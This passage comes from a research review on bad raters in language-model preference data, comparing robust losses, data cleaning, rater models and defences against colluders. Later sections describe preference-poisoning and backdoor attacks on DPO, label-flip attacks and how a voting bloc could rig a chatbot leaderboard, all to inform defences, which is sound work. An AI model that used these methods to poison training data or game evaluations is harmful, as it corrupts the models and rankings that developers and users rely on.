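| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback, 1-billion-parameter model | 40%, patterned | 64% | 67% | 58% | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback, 8-billion-parameter model | 40%, patterned | 56% | 56% | 56% | 69% |

Robust DPO beat ordinary DPO by only one or two points when labels were flipped at random, as its theory assumes. When the flips followed a pattern, its results ranged from 49 points better than ordinary DPO to 6 points worse. Label smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO throughout Zhang and colleagues' experiments but better on HH Golden. These results make it hard to recommend either loss as a safe default.

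The studies' own methods did best in every row, but each had an advantage that a developer wouldn't have. Collaborative reward modelling uses an assumed noise rate to set the share of labels it drops, and that rate is easy to choose when the experimenter added the noise. Accuracy changed little, though, when the method kept anywhere from 70% to 90% of the pairs. Xu and colleagues flipped labels using the same kind of formula that their method fits to the data, and real raters' mistakes may not follow that formula.

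*Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the noise rate during training instead of assuming one. The method calculates the probability that each label is correct, then uses that probability to weight the recorded label and its reverse. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers with those of a reference model, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised this win rate from 28.5% under ordinary DPO to 35.5%.

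That gain depends heavily on the method's starting guess about what share of the labels are correct. The 35.5% result came from a guess of 90%. Guesses of 99%, 75% and 55% all gave about 31%, which is still better than ordinary DPO, but by less than half as much.

### Cleaning existing preference data

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of cleaning bad labels and tolerating them in data where the errors occur naturally rather than being injected. Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, tests 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets and combines the two best with eight training algorithms, including robust DPO.

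The most successful method scores each pair with a committee of six public reward models and removes the pair if more than half of them score the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The table shows the effect on ordinary and robust DPO. The scores in the table are average rewards from a reward model not used in the cleaning. They have no natural unit, but higher is better.

| Dataset | DPO, all pairs | DPO, after removal | Robust DPO, all pairs | Robust DPO, after removal |
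|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 4.24 | 5.39 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 4.90 | 6.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.81 | 6.16 |

On all four datasets, robust DPO scored below ordinary DPO when both were trained on uncleaned data. Even when trained on cleaned data, robust DPO scored below ordinary DPO trained on the full dataset.

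Differences in tuning could explain much of why tolerance did so badly. Yeh and Li list one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for all the algorithms, and ordinary DPO beat all seven alternatives on three of the four uncleaned datasets. Those settings may suit DPO better than the alternatives. Robust DPO may also have had a poorly chosen flip rate.

The gains from removal are more informative, because each compares the same algorithm with and without removal. If robust DPO had already neutralised the bad labels, removing them should have helped it much less than it helped ordinary DPO. The two gained nearly the same amount on three datasets, and robust DPO gained about half as much on PKU-SafeRLHF. At least with these settings, using robust DPO didn't make removal unnecessary. Removal by majority vote raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of eight algorithms and four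 datasets.

It is less clear that the committee's gain came from removing wrong labels. Another cleaning method ignores labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts it rates most complex. On Anthropic-HH, this discards about 96% of the data, yet it raised DPO's score from 6.00 to 6.72, a gain more than half as large as the committee's. Yeh and Li inspected 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Removing those pairs improves the dataset even if the rater did nothing wrong.

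Using reward models both to clean the data and to score the result is also somewhat circular. The scoring model wasn't on the committee, but it may reward the same kinds of responses, in which case training on data cleaned by the committee will raise a model's score. Yeh and Li checked two other scoring models and found broadly the same ranking of methods. They also compared human judgments with GPT-4o's and found substantial agreement, which is reassuring about GPT-4o as a judge, though they checked only 50 examples.

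These results don't show how many good labels the committee removed. Real preference data have no answer key, so Yeh and Li could measure only the quality of the trained model. If the committee had systematically removed the choices of an honest minority, its score might have gone up. The benchmark also removes pairs rather than raters, and it uses no information about who labelled each pair. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and a mixture of people and AI labelled PKU-SafeRLHF.

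### When cleaning makes things worse

Most of the other cleaning methods were unreliable. Eight of the 13 methods remove pairs, and under DPO they raised the average reward in 19 of 32 combinations of method and dataset. Only removal by majority vote raised it on all four datasets. These counts probably overstate how well the methods work, because for methods that remove a fixed share of the data, Yeh and Li tried four shares and reported the best result.

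When the committee removed only the pairs that all six models rejected, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 3.27, compared with 6.32 with no cleaning and 8.48 with removal by majority vote. It is hard to explain why this did so much damage, since the unanimous rule removes a subset of the pairs that the majority rule removes. The training run may have gone wrong, and differences between single runs may also account for some of the benchmark's other results.

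The remaining five methods reverse suspect labels instead of removing them. Removal gave a higher average reward in 16 of 20 direct comparisons, and reversal beat no cleaning in only three of 20 cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing the labels that the majority rejected reduced the score from 6.32 to 3.18. Reversal doesn't help if both responses are harmful or the prompt makes no sense, and reversing a correct label turns a good example into a bad one.

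Reversing labels may work better when there is a clear right answer. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trains simulated robots from comparisons of their movements. A program labels the comparisons using a known reward and makes mistakes at a set rate, so an incorrect label is the reverse of the correct one. The method keeps labels that fit the current reward model reasonably well, drops those that fit poorly, and reverses only those the model considers less than 0.1% likely. Cheng and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods when labels were noisy. They also partly train the reward model before the first labels arrive, because early mistakes in selecting data tend to compound.

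### Adding a rater model to DPO

Committees of reward models work without information about who gave each label. Reliability-guided preference optimization, the method from Huang and colleagues described earlier, uses that information. It fits a Dawid-Skene model and then weights each pair by how strongly reliable raters agree. MultiPref is a good test because it identifies its 227 raters. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests.

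| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without low-confidence labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| DPO with agreement weights, no rater model | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| DPO with rater model, no agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| DPO with both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The rater model accounts for most of the improvement. Agreement weights alone barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 result and worsened the Arena-Hard result. The second row is a simple filter that removes labels the raters themselves marked as guesses or as "not confident".

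However, the rater model also changes how many pairs the language model trains on. Huang and colleagues discarded ties, which made up 12% of pairs when every rater's vote counted equally and 29% with the rater model. Training with the rater model therefore used about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200, which explains why each pass through the data took 19% less time. Some or all of the improvement may come from discarding close pairs, which doesn't require knowing which raters are reliable.

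The comparison with confidence filtering can't settle this, because that filter removed only 4% of the labels. A fairer control would discard as many pairs as the rater model did, choosing those with the closest votes. If DPO did just as well on the remaining pairs, the estimates of raters' reliability would add nothing.

The HelpSteer2 results make this explanation more plausible. That dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The six resulting "raters" probably combine many people. The method still raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.8% to 31.8%, a slightly larger gain than on MultiPref, while the share of ties rose from 12% to 32%.

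Huang and colleagues argue that the stand-ins capture real differences, because some positions have higher average scores or wider gaps between responses. But the later positions exist only for pairs that received extra labels, so the differences may come from the pairs themselves. HelpSteer2 shows that the whole procedure can help without real identities, but it can't show that the procedure finds unreliable people.

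The size of the gain is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues list a single random seed. When they varied the setting that controls how steeply the weights rise with agreement, the length-controlled win rate moved between 36.1% and 39.1% with no clear trend, a range about as wide as the gain. Still, the method raised this win rate in all 12 combinations of dataset, base model and training algorithm tested, which would be unlikely if it did nothing. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone had left both models worse than before training.

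Most of the estimated reliability scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, with a few below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores mainly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. A filter that removed everyone below 0.4 would therefore mostly remove raters whose reliability the developer knew almost nothing about.

### Using comparisons to repair the training examples

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses unreliable comparisons to correct the example answers on which a developer first fine-tunes the model. The fine-tuned model writes an alternative to each example answer, and a rater compares the two. The alternative replaces the original if the rater prefers it. The developer then fine-tunes a new model on the revised examples and repeats the process.

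Ye and colleagues had small models supervise larger ones to simulate raters who can't judge the work properly. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model supplied both the example answers and the comparisons for training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. A small model's mistakes are more systematic than randomly flipped labels, because a model that can't do a particular step will get it wrong repeatedly. DPO produced little or no improvement over fine-tuning on the flawed examples, and sometimes made the model worse. Iterative label refinement improved the model on maths, database code and safe instruction-following.

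DPO failed because no strength of penalty for drifting from the starting model worked well. When the penalty was weak, the larger model learned to exploit errors in the comparisons, and when it was strong, the model couldn't change enough to unlearn the mistakes in the original examples. DPO did improve the model when a perfect judge made the comparisons, so unreliable feedback was at least part of the problem. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a stronger penalty didn't protect DPO from noise.

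Bad labels probably harm refinement less because a mistaken comparison only puts one worse answer among thousands of examples, whereas in DPO it also teaches the model to avoid the better answer. Ye and colleagues found the same advantage with people who had to write and compare answers under time pressure. Refinement is a form of tolerance, since it keeps every comparison without trying to identify bad raters. But the only options are the original example and what the model writes, so if raters share a preference for long answers, each round could make the examples longer.

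### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares removing raters with tolerating them. PrefCleanBench removes pairs without information about who labelled them. Huang and colleagues know who the raters are on MultiPref but keep all of them. Cao and colleagues' method can estimate a separate reliability for each rater, and in a small test with two simulated raters, its estimates closely tracked their true error rates. But the datasets in the main experiments had no rater identities, so the method treated all the labels as coming from one person.

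The studies also ignore the cost of replacing what they remove. A fair test would give both approaches the same budget.

MultiPref, with about 41,800 labels on 10,461 pairs, is large enough for such a test. If the least reliable raters had supplied a tenth of the labels, a developer who removed them would need to buy about 4,200 replacements. For the same money, a developer who kept everyone could get four labels on each of about 1,050 new pairs, ignoring the cost of generating the responses. One model would train on the repaired dataset with ordinary DPO, and the other on the larger, uncleaned dataset with a tolerant loss. A third version should remove raters at random and replace their labels, to check that any benefit comes from removing the right people.

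## Experiments with coordinated and subtle raters

Most of those training experiments spread the bad labels across the whole dataset and reported average results. Coordinated raters, and subtle raters who lie only about a chosen subset of comparisons, can reverse the result on the comparisons they care about while barely changing the average.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose honest raters prefer the better of two responses with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of the labels on that comparison always goes to the worse one. The better response then gets $(1-s)p$ of the labels, which is less than half once

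$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

If 80% of honest raters prefer the better response, coordinated raters must supply 37.5% of the labels to reverse the majority. If only 55% do, 9.1% is enough. A dataset can therefore look safe on average and still rank responses wrongly in its closest comparisons. Reversing a close comparison usually does little harm, but it can matter a great deal if someone wants the model to favour one company's product over a similar one.

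Bad raters are more dangerous when they can choose which items they label. A group that gives 1% of all labels can supply half the labels on a topic that makes up 2% of the data, which is enough to force a tie even when all the honest raters agree.

Random assignment prevents this by holding the group to about 1% of the labels on every topic. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, the group then supplies 20 of the 2,000 labels on the topic instead of 1,000, and an 80% preference falls only to 79.2%.

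Letting raters skip items freely removes the protection, because the group can skip everything outside the topic. That would mean skipping 98% of the items it receives, so a limit on skipping works well. If no rater may skip more than 20% of their items, the group's share of the topic's labels can rise only from 1% to 1.25%.

Specialist topics are harder to protect. If only ten qualified raters label the medical questions, each supplies a tenth of the labels, which is enough for one bad rater to reverse a 55% preference.

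### Attacks on rater models

A rater model can reduce the influence of crude saboteurs. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) added simulated bad raters to three recorded datasets and combined the labels with Dawid-Skene. Each bad rater got a random set of items, about as many as the average honest rater. When the bad raters always contradicted the consensus, the model gave them low reliability scores and they had little effect.

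Bad raters who mixed true answers with false ones were far more damaging. Dawid-Skene scored them as highly as good honest raters. On a task of judging whether smiles in photographs were genuine, the bad raters changed nearly half of the final labels when they made up 27% of the raters. On a task about tweets, where each item had 20 labels, they changed at most about 2%.

Even two such raters, labelling 250 photographs each, changed more than 10% of the smile labels, or more than 213 of 2,134. Together they labelled at most 500 photographs, so their false labels must often have decided the result, either directly or by shifting the model's estimates of the honest raters.

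These figures describe a worst case, since the simulated raters knew every honest label in advance. They also count any changed label as a success for the attack, even if the change corrects a wrong label. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) points out this flaw and measures accuracy instead. It compares eight ways of combining labels on the product and tweet datasets described earlier.

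When the bad raters gave wrong answers to everything, Dawid-Skene was one of the two most resistant methods. When they gave wrong answers only on a chosen fifth of the product pairs or a tenth of the tweets, it was among the worst methods on those items. Its overall accuracy went up because the bad raters answered everything else correctly, but those correct answers also led Dawid-Skene to give them enough weight to outvote honest raters on the chosen items.

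The two most resistant methods in this test were a neural network that doesn't explicitly estimate each rater's reliability and a version of majority vote that penalises raters whose answers few others share. Most other methods for finding the truth in conflicting reports assume that errors come from unavoidable randomness, according to *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), but that assumption fails when raters choose their errors.

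Tahmasebian and colleagues also found that more labels per item made the attacks less effective, while more labels per rater made little difference. The second finding seems to conflict with the theory, which predicts that more labels per rater should help when the bad labels come from a limited group of raters. But the bad raters in that test were always wrong and each gave at least 100 labels, which is already plenty to identify them.

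### When bad raters choose how much to label

In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues simulated bad raters who could also choose which items to label. In one experiment, five bad raters each labelled half of the dataset. The third column of the table is derived from the dataset sizes, and the last column averages the damage across eight ways of combining labels, including majority vote and Dawid-Skene.

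| Task | Bad raters' share of all raters | Bad raters' share of all labels | Correct results overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event came first? | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Is a tweet positive? | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Do two product listings match? | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The second column makes these attacks look more efficient than they were. On the product task, the average honest rater labelled 142 pairs, while each bad rater labelled about 4,160. If the five bad raters had each labelled 142 pairs, they would have supplied 2.8% of the labels instead of 45%. A cap on labels per rater would limit this kind of attack.

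Hiding raters' answers from one another also helps. In a smaller test where the simulated raters could see honest labels for only 30% of the items, they overturned fewer than 2% of the correct results on every task.

Chen and colleagues then gave the raters ten gold questions. They write that their bad raters outscored honest ones, but their figures show this on only two of the four tasks. The bad raters averaged 87% against the honest raters' 80% on tweets and 90.5% against 79% on products, but about 75% against 84% on the other two. Even on those two, ten questions are far too few to tell the groups apart reliably, since the formula for gold questions given earlier puts the number needed to distinguish a 75% rater from an 84% rater at about 230.

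Raters who followed Miao and colleagues' strategy scored far below honest raters on the same ten questions. Bad raters help decide the labels that a rater model checks them against, but they can't influence the answers to gold questions. Gold questions can therefore catch raters whom Dawid-Skene misses, as long as the questions cover the kind of item those raters lie about.

### Why matching errors look like expertise

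Colluders have another advantage over a lone saboteur, because a rater model counts their agreement with one another as evidence of accuracy. An earlier example showed this with two copiers and one honest rater, but it can happen even when honest raters are a large majority.

Suppose ten raters label every pair. Seven are honest, each 70% accurate with independent errors. The other three always agree with each other and are right half the time. The table shows what Dawid-Skene estimates if it starts from vote shares, gives each rater a single accuracy, and has plenty of pairs.

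| | True accuracy | Estimate after one round | Estimate after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest rater | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Each colluder | 50% | 65% | 79% |

The colluders score higher in the first round because each always agrees with the other two. Their higher scores give them more weight, which moves the estimated answers closer to theirs and raises their scores again. By the third round, the three colluders outweigh the seven honest raters even when all seven disagree with them. The model's answers are then right only 50% of the time, while a simple majority vote would be right about 74%.

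Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, found the same pattern in a larger simulation of 60 raters and 5,000 items. The colluders gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the number of colluders grew, Dawid-Skene's accuracy dropped quickly to about 50%, while majority vote's declined more gradually.

### Defences against collusion

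Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, adapt the method described earlier for estimating accuracy from agreement rates. Skill is scaled so that a guesser has 0 and a perfect rater has 1, and the product of two raters' skills can be calculated from their agreement rate. Dividing that product by one rater's estimated skill gives an estimate of the other's.

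A rater who shares items with 20 others gets 20 estimates. The method discards the $F$ highest and the $F$ lowest, averages the rest, and repeats this for everyone until the estimates stop changing. If at most $F$ of the 20 others are bad, any bad estimate that survives must lie within the range of the honest ones, so it can't distort the average much. Raters who turn out to be wrong more often than chance get a negative weight, which reverses their votes.

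The guarantee depends on which raters rate the same items. Under random assignment, the share of bad raters that the theorem allows shrinks as the crowd grows, but it would still be about 16% with ten billion raters.

Ma and Olshevsky tested the method on 17 recorded datasets with simulated colluders, and it had the lowest error on 16 of them. On five of the larger datasets, its error stayed around 10% until almost half of the raters were colluding. In a separate simulation with 80 raters, it withstood up to 28 colluders, more than any rival method.

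Two features of these tests favour the method. First, the colluders on the recorded datasets were wrong 90% of the time, so reversing their votes produced answers that were 90% correct. When the simulated colluders were right about half the time, reversal gained nothing and the error rose to about 35%. Second, each simulated colluder labelled ten times as many items as an honest rater. In the standard setting, 20 colluders out of 80 raters supplied about 77% of the labels, so the other methods' failure is unsurprising. Most of those methods did much better once colluders labelled about as many items as everyone else.

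Traganitis and Giannakis try to separate the colluders from the honest raters. If errors are independent, a few numbers per rater can describe how often honest raters agree with everyone else. Colluders agree with each other in ways that don't fit those numbers. The method sorts raters into two groups on this basis. It then treats either the larger group or the group containing a rater the developer already trusts as honest.

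The method combines the other group's labels into a single answer per item instead of discarding them, and treats that answer as coming from one additional rater, much like the bloc vote that Shapley and Grofman suggest for raters with related errors. On six recorded datasets, this usually beat Ma and Olshevsky's method. The version with one trusted rater kept working even when most of the raters were colluding.

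Detection was almost perfect when the colluders answered correctly on every item they didn't falsify. It was much worse when they also made ordinary, independent mistakes. If such colluders falsified only a small share of the items, the method put all the raters in one group and detected no colluders.

A simpler check is to look for pairs of raters whose answers are suspiciously similar. Two honest raters who are each 80% accurate will agree 68% of the time if their errors are independent, so they will agree on ten items in a row about 2% of the time. MultiPref's 227 raters form 25,651 possible pairs, so if every pair had ten items in common, about 540 honest pairs would match perfectly by chance. With 30 items in common, the expected number falls below one.

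Independent raters match more often when they are more accurate or the items are easier. Two raters who are each 95% accurate will match on all 30 items about 5% of the time. Shared mistakes on gold questions are stronger evidence of copying, because two independent raters with 80% accuracy are both wrong only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for two copiers with the same accuracy. Neither check can distinguish raters who conspire from raters who use the same chatbot, although the developer may want to remove both groups.

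Detectors can also stop working once raters know about them. In *Man vs. Machine*, classifiers identified people paid to run malicious campaigns on Weibo, a Chinese social network, with 95% to 99% accuracy, but became highly vulnerable when those people changed their behaviour.

A developer can instead limit the colluders' influence without identifying them. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies a group in which up to $k$ members may collude after seeing everyone else's reports. It proves that the best rule for one common measure of error is to drop the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports and average the rest, if the share of colluders is small enough. The unavoidable loss depends on that share, not on the group's size.

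This rule works better for questions with a true answer than for preferences. If ten raters split 7 to 3 and the developer allows for two colluders, the rule drops two votes from each side and leaves 5 to 1. A 70% preference becomes 83%, which would exaggerate the difference between the responses if the split reflected honest disagreement. With four labels per pair and one possible colluder, a 3-to-1 vote becomes 2 to 0, so the rule gives the same winner as a majority vote.

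### Poisoned preference data

In preference poisoning experiments, researchers deliberately add false preference data and measure the effect on the trained model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* traces these experiments from Rando and Tramèr's work in 2023 through a series of later studies, all of which found that training on human feedback was vulnerable.

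*SAFER* (2025) summarises two results from 2024 that involved corrupting very little data. Pathmanathan and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data for DPO. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Wu and colleagues manipulated models by reversing only 0.3% of the labels, despite conventional defences. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, that would be 50 pairs and 30 labels.

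The reversal threshold helps explain why a backdoor needs so little data. If the trigger is a phrase that honest data never contain, the 50 poisoned pairs are 0.5% of the dataset but 100% of the examples from which the model learns how to respond to the trigger.

Tolerant losses that rely on an average flip rate offer almost no protection here. With a flip rate of 0.5%, robust DPO gives each recorded label a weight of 1.005 and its reverse a weight of −0.005, so the poisoned pairs still train the model at almost full strength. Filtering may work better if the poisoned choice is obviously bad, because a committee of reward models trained on other data could reject it. The committee would be unlikely to reject a label that favours one of two good answers because that answer names a certain brand.

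A rater who only labels pairs usually can't insert a new trigger, because someone else writes the prompts and responses. Developers lose this protection if they let raters write their own prompts. Even a rater who only labels may be able to exploit a word that is already in the data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier attack called RankPoison, in which a malicious rater reversed selected labels. The trained model then wrote unusually long responses whenever a prompt began with a trigger word.

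The same paper reports that experiments with PoisonBench, a benchmark for such attacks, found a log-linear relationship between the amount of poisoned data and the effect. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the poisoned share, going from 0.5% to 1% adds as much as going from 5% to 10%. This would limit the benefit of imperfect filters, because removing half of the poisoned labels would reduce the effect by the same fixed amount however many there were.

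The number of bad labels an attack needs also depends on the attacker's goal and on what they can change. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites a 2025 proof that misleading a model by adding false pairs may take a large number of them, and a 2026 attack that needs to reverse only a small, carefully selected subset of labels. Selecting such a subset requires access to much of the dataset. A rater who sees 1% of the pairs would have to reverse almost a third of their labels to reach 0.3% of the total, and could choose only from the pairs they received.

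*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that reversing a label shifts the training of a reward model much as it shifts DPO. In DPO, the shift acts on the language model itself. With a separate reward model, the damage to the final model also depends on the second stage of training, including the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. A developer who uses a reward model should therefore test the final model as well as the reward model.

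Most of this research assumes that false labels get into the data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies poisoned preferences for image generators, notes that developers often buy preference data from large crowds, but it explicitly assumes, rather than shows, that an attacker can access those crowds. The experiments provide evidence of what a small number of false labels could do, but little evidence of how often anyone tries to insert them.

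### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by visitors' votes are more exposed to bad raters than paid labelling projects are, because almost anyone can take part. Visitors see two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and a Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into ratings.

A small bloc of votes can change a close ranking. Suppose a model has 10,000 votes against equally strong opponents and has won half of them. About 420 extra votes that always favour it, or 4% of its new total, raise its win rate to 52%. On the Elo scale, which many leaderboards use, that is a gain of about 14 points, enough to overtake any rival with a smaller lead.

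Random pairing makes this more work. If the model appears in 2% of comparisons, the group has to go through about 21,000 comparisons to cast 420 votes for it. Anonymity helps only as long as voters can't recognise a model from its answers. If they can, and they may leave without voting, the group can skip the other 98%, as raters can when a labelling project lets them skip freely. Limiting votes per person would help, but the site has to be able to tell when one person is using several accounts.

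Ma and Olshevsky mention a similar problem on review sites such as Yelp, where business owners have a reason to post fake reviews and users choose what to rate. They suggest asking users to rate some randomly chosen items as well. This would create more overlap between honest users and suspicious ones, which their method needs to estimate reliability.

### Where each approach fails

Filtering raters by agreement can be worse than doing nothing when some raters coordinate, because it may remove honest raters and keep the colluders. Filtering becomes much safer with an outside reference, such as gold questions or one trusted rater. Tolerating bad raters works while the colluders stay below the reversal threshold on each comparison. Above that threshold, a loss that merges all the labels cannot recover the honest preference, and capping labels per rater doesn't help if the group can keep adding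 accounts. Both approaches fail when colluders supply most of the labels on a topic and the developer has no trusted answers for it.

Subtle raters are harder to filter, even when they act alone. If someone lies only about a topic that makes up 2% of the data, only about one in 50 of the gold questions they see will be on that topic, so their overall score will barely change. Tolerating such raters is the better choice when many people rate the topic, because random assignment then keeps each rater's share of the labels small. Tolerance fails when only a few people rate the topic, or when the false labels are the only examples of their kind.

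When a rare topic has only a few raters and no gold questions, neither filtering bad raters nor tolerating them offers much protection. The easiest remedy is to write gold questions for that topic. An honest rater who is 90% accurate has a one in a thousand chance of getting three in a row wrong, while a rater who always lies about the topic would miss all three unless they recognised the test.

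## What changes in the data when inconsistent raters are removed

The attack experiments used simulated saboteurs, so the researchers knew which raters were bad. Bad raters aren't labeled in real preference data, but raters who contradict themselves are obvious candidates. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in two public datasets and estimated what would change if a developer removed the least consistent raters.

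### How often raters contradict themselves

The first dataset, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), contains 68,371 scores that 1,500 people gave to chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 100. For the second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. They paired items with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if a rater's scores for the two items differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of such differences.

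By this test, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine and not caused by a few unreliable people.

The PRISM median probably exaggerates the problem. An appendix counts 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cutoff, 55% of them inconsistent, and the median seems to come from this larger pool. Much of the pool may consist of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM showed raters up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, which makes up to six pairs per conversation, or up to about 48,000 in all. The raters' job was to give those answers different scores. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical responses.

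The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected different scores within four of them. For example, they considered a question about what personal details a school records more harmful than one about how it records grades. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful a score more than 15 points higher than the other. A stricter count that allows for these expected differences gives 78 inconsistent cases, or 11.6%.

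Some contradictions are still hard to excuse, such as one rater's scores of 100 and 0 for two differently worded requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems. On the three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

### Why consistent raters seem stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to study the effect of removing raters. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each rater's scores within a theme. They then divided this by the variance expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than a random selection of that rater's scores.

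The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the ratings more permissive. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half the shift they attribute to filtering, because their 13.2-point figure is the gap between the two halves.

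A ceiling effect could produce part of the correlation, because someone who scores everything near 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points. The ratio largely avoids this problem, since such a rater's scores also vary little when grouped at random. But it doesn't rule out a ceiling within the more harmful themes.

Suppose a lenient rater gives the five prompts in each of two harmful themes scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and those in a mild theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater judges every prompt 40 points more harmful, but the scale stops at 100, so the strict rater's scores in each harmful theme are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The strict rater's average ratio is 0.23, compared with 0.31 for the lenient rater, and looks more consistent only because scores can't exceed 100. With one harmful theme and one mild one, the two raters' averages are nearly equal, so the size of the effect depends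 on the mix of prompts. The appendices don't test for this effect. One way to test for it would be to repeat the analysis using only themes in which few scores reach 100.

The ratio may also penalise careful reading. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to span many levels of harm, so two prompts on the same theme can deserve very different scores. A rater who scores every self-harm prompt 95 gets a lower ratio than one who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a dangerous request.

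### How many harm judgments change

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated filtering by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and checking whether most of them scored the prompt above 50 for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the majority judgment on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The most quoted figure, 18.6%, seems to add the two together, although a developer who filters would see only the first change.

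Even 11.3% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change the majority. Keeping a random half of the raters would also reverse some judgments by chance, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Filtering changes some labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether those changes would improve a reward model. Some evidence suggests that the unfiltered PRISM scores are useful. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with DPO on the pooled preferences and invited 530 of the original raters back two years later to compare four models blind. The raters preferred the trained model's first response in 28.5% of trials and the starting model's in 22.0%. Longer responses explained much of this advantage, and preference training also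 made the models more flattering, so the model learned some shared biases from the data along with real preferences.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of unstable ratings need different treatment. They classified 44 PRISM cases in which a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt.

| Kind of response | Example | Cases | Proposed treatment |
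|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion but answers anyway | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or down-weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the task or scale distorts the answer | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
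| Genuine preference, here one that is not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it, using methods that allow for different views |

Removing the response is the main remedy only for non-attitudes. For constructed preferences, a replacement rater would face the same badly framed question.

The classification is a matter of judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they saw no plausible reason to prefer one score over another. But a rater might score a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it and later score it 50 because it is unremarkable. This inconsistency would be a problem with the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether such a reply is acceptable.

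Some of the repeats may not have happened at different times. Kirk and colleagues report that, after the opening prompt, PRISM showed raters two responses from one model at each turn. If the model produced the same text twice, a rater could have scored identical responses side by side.

### Why screening by profile doesn't help

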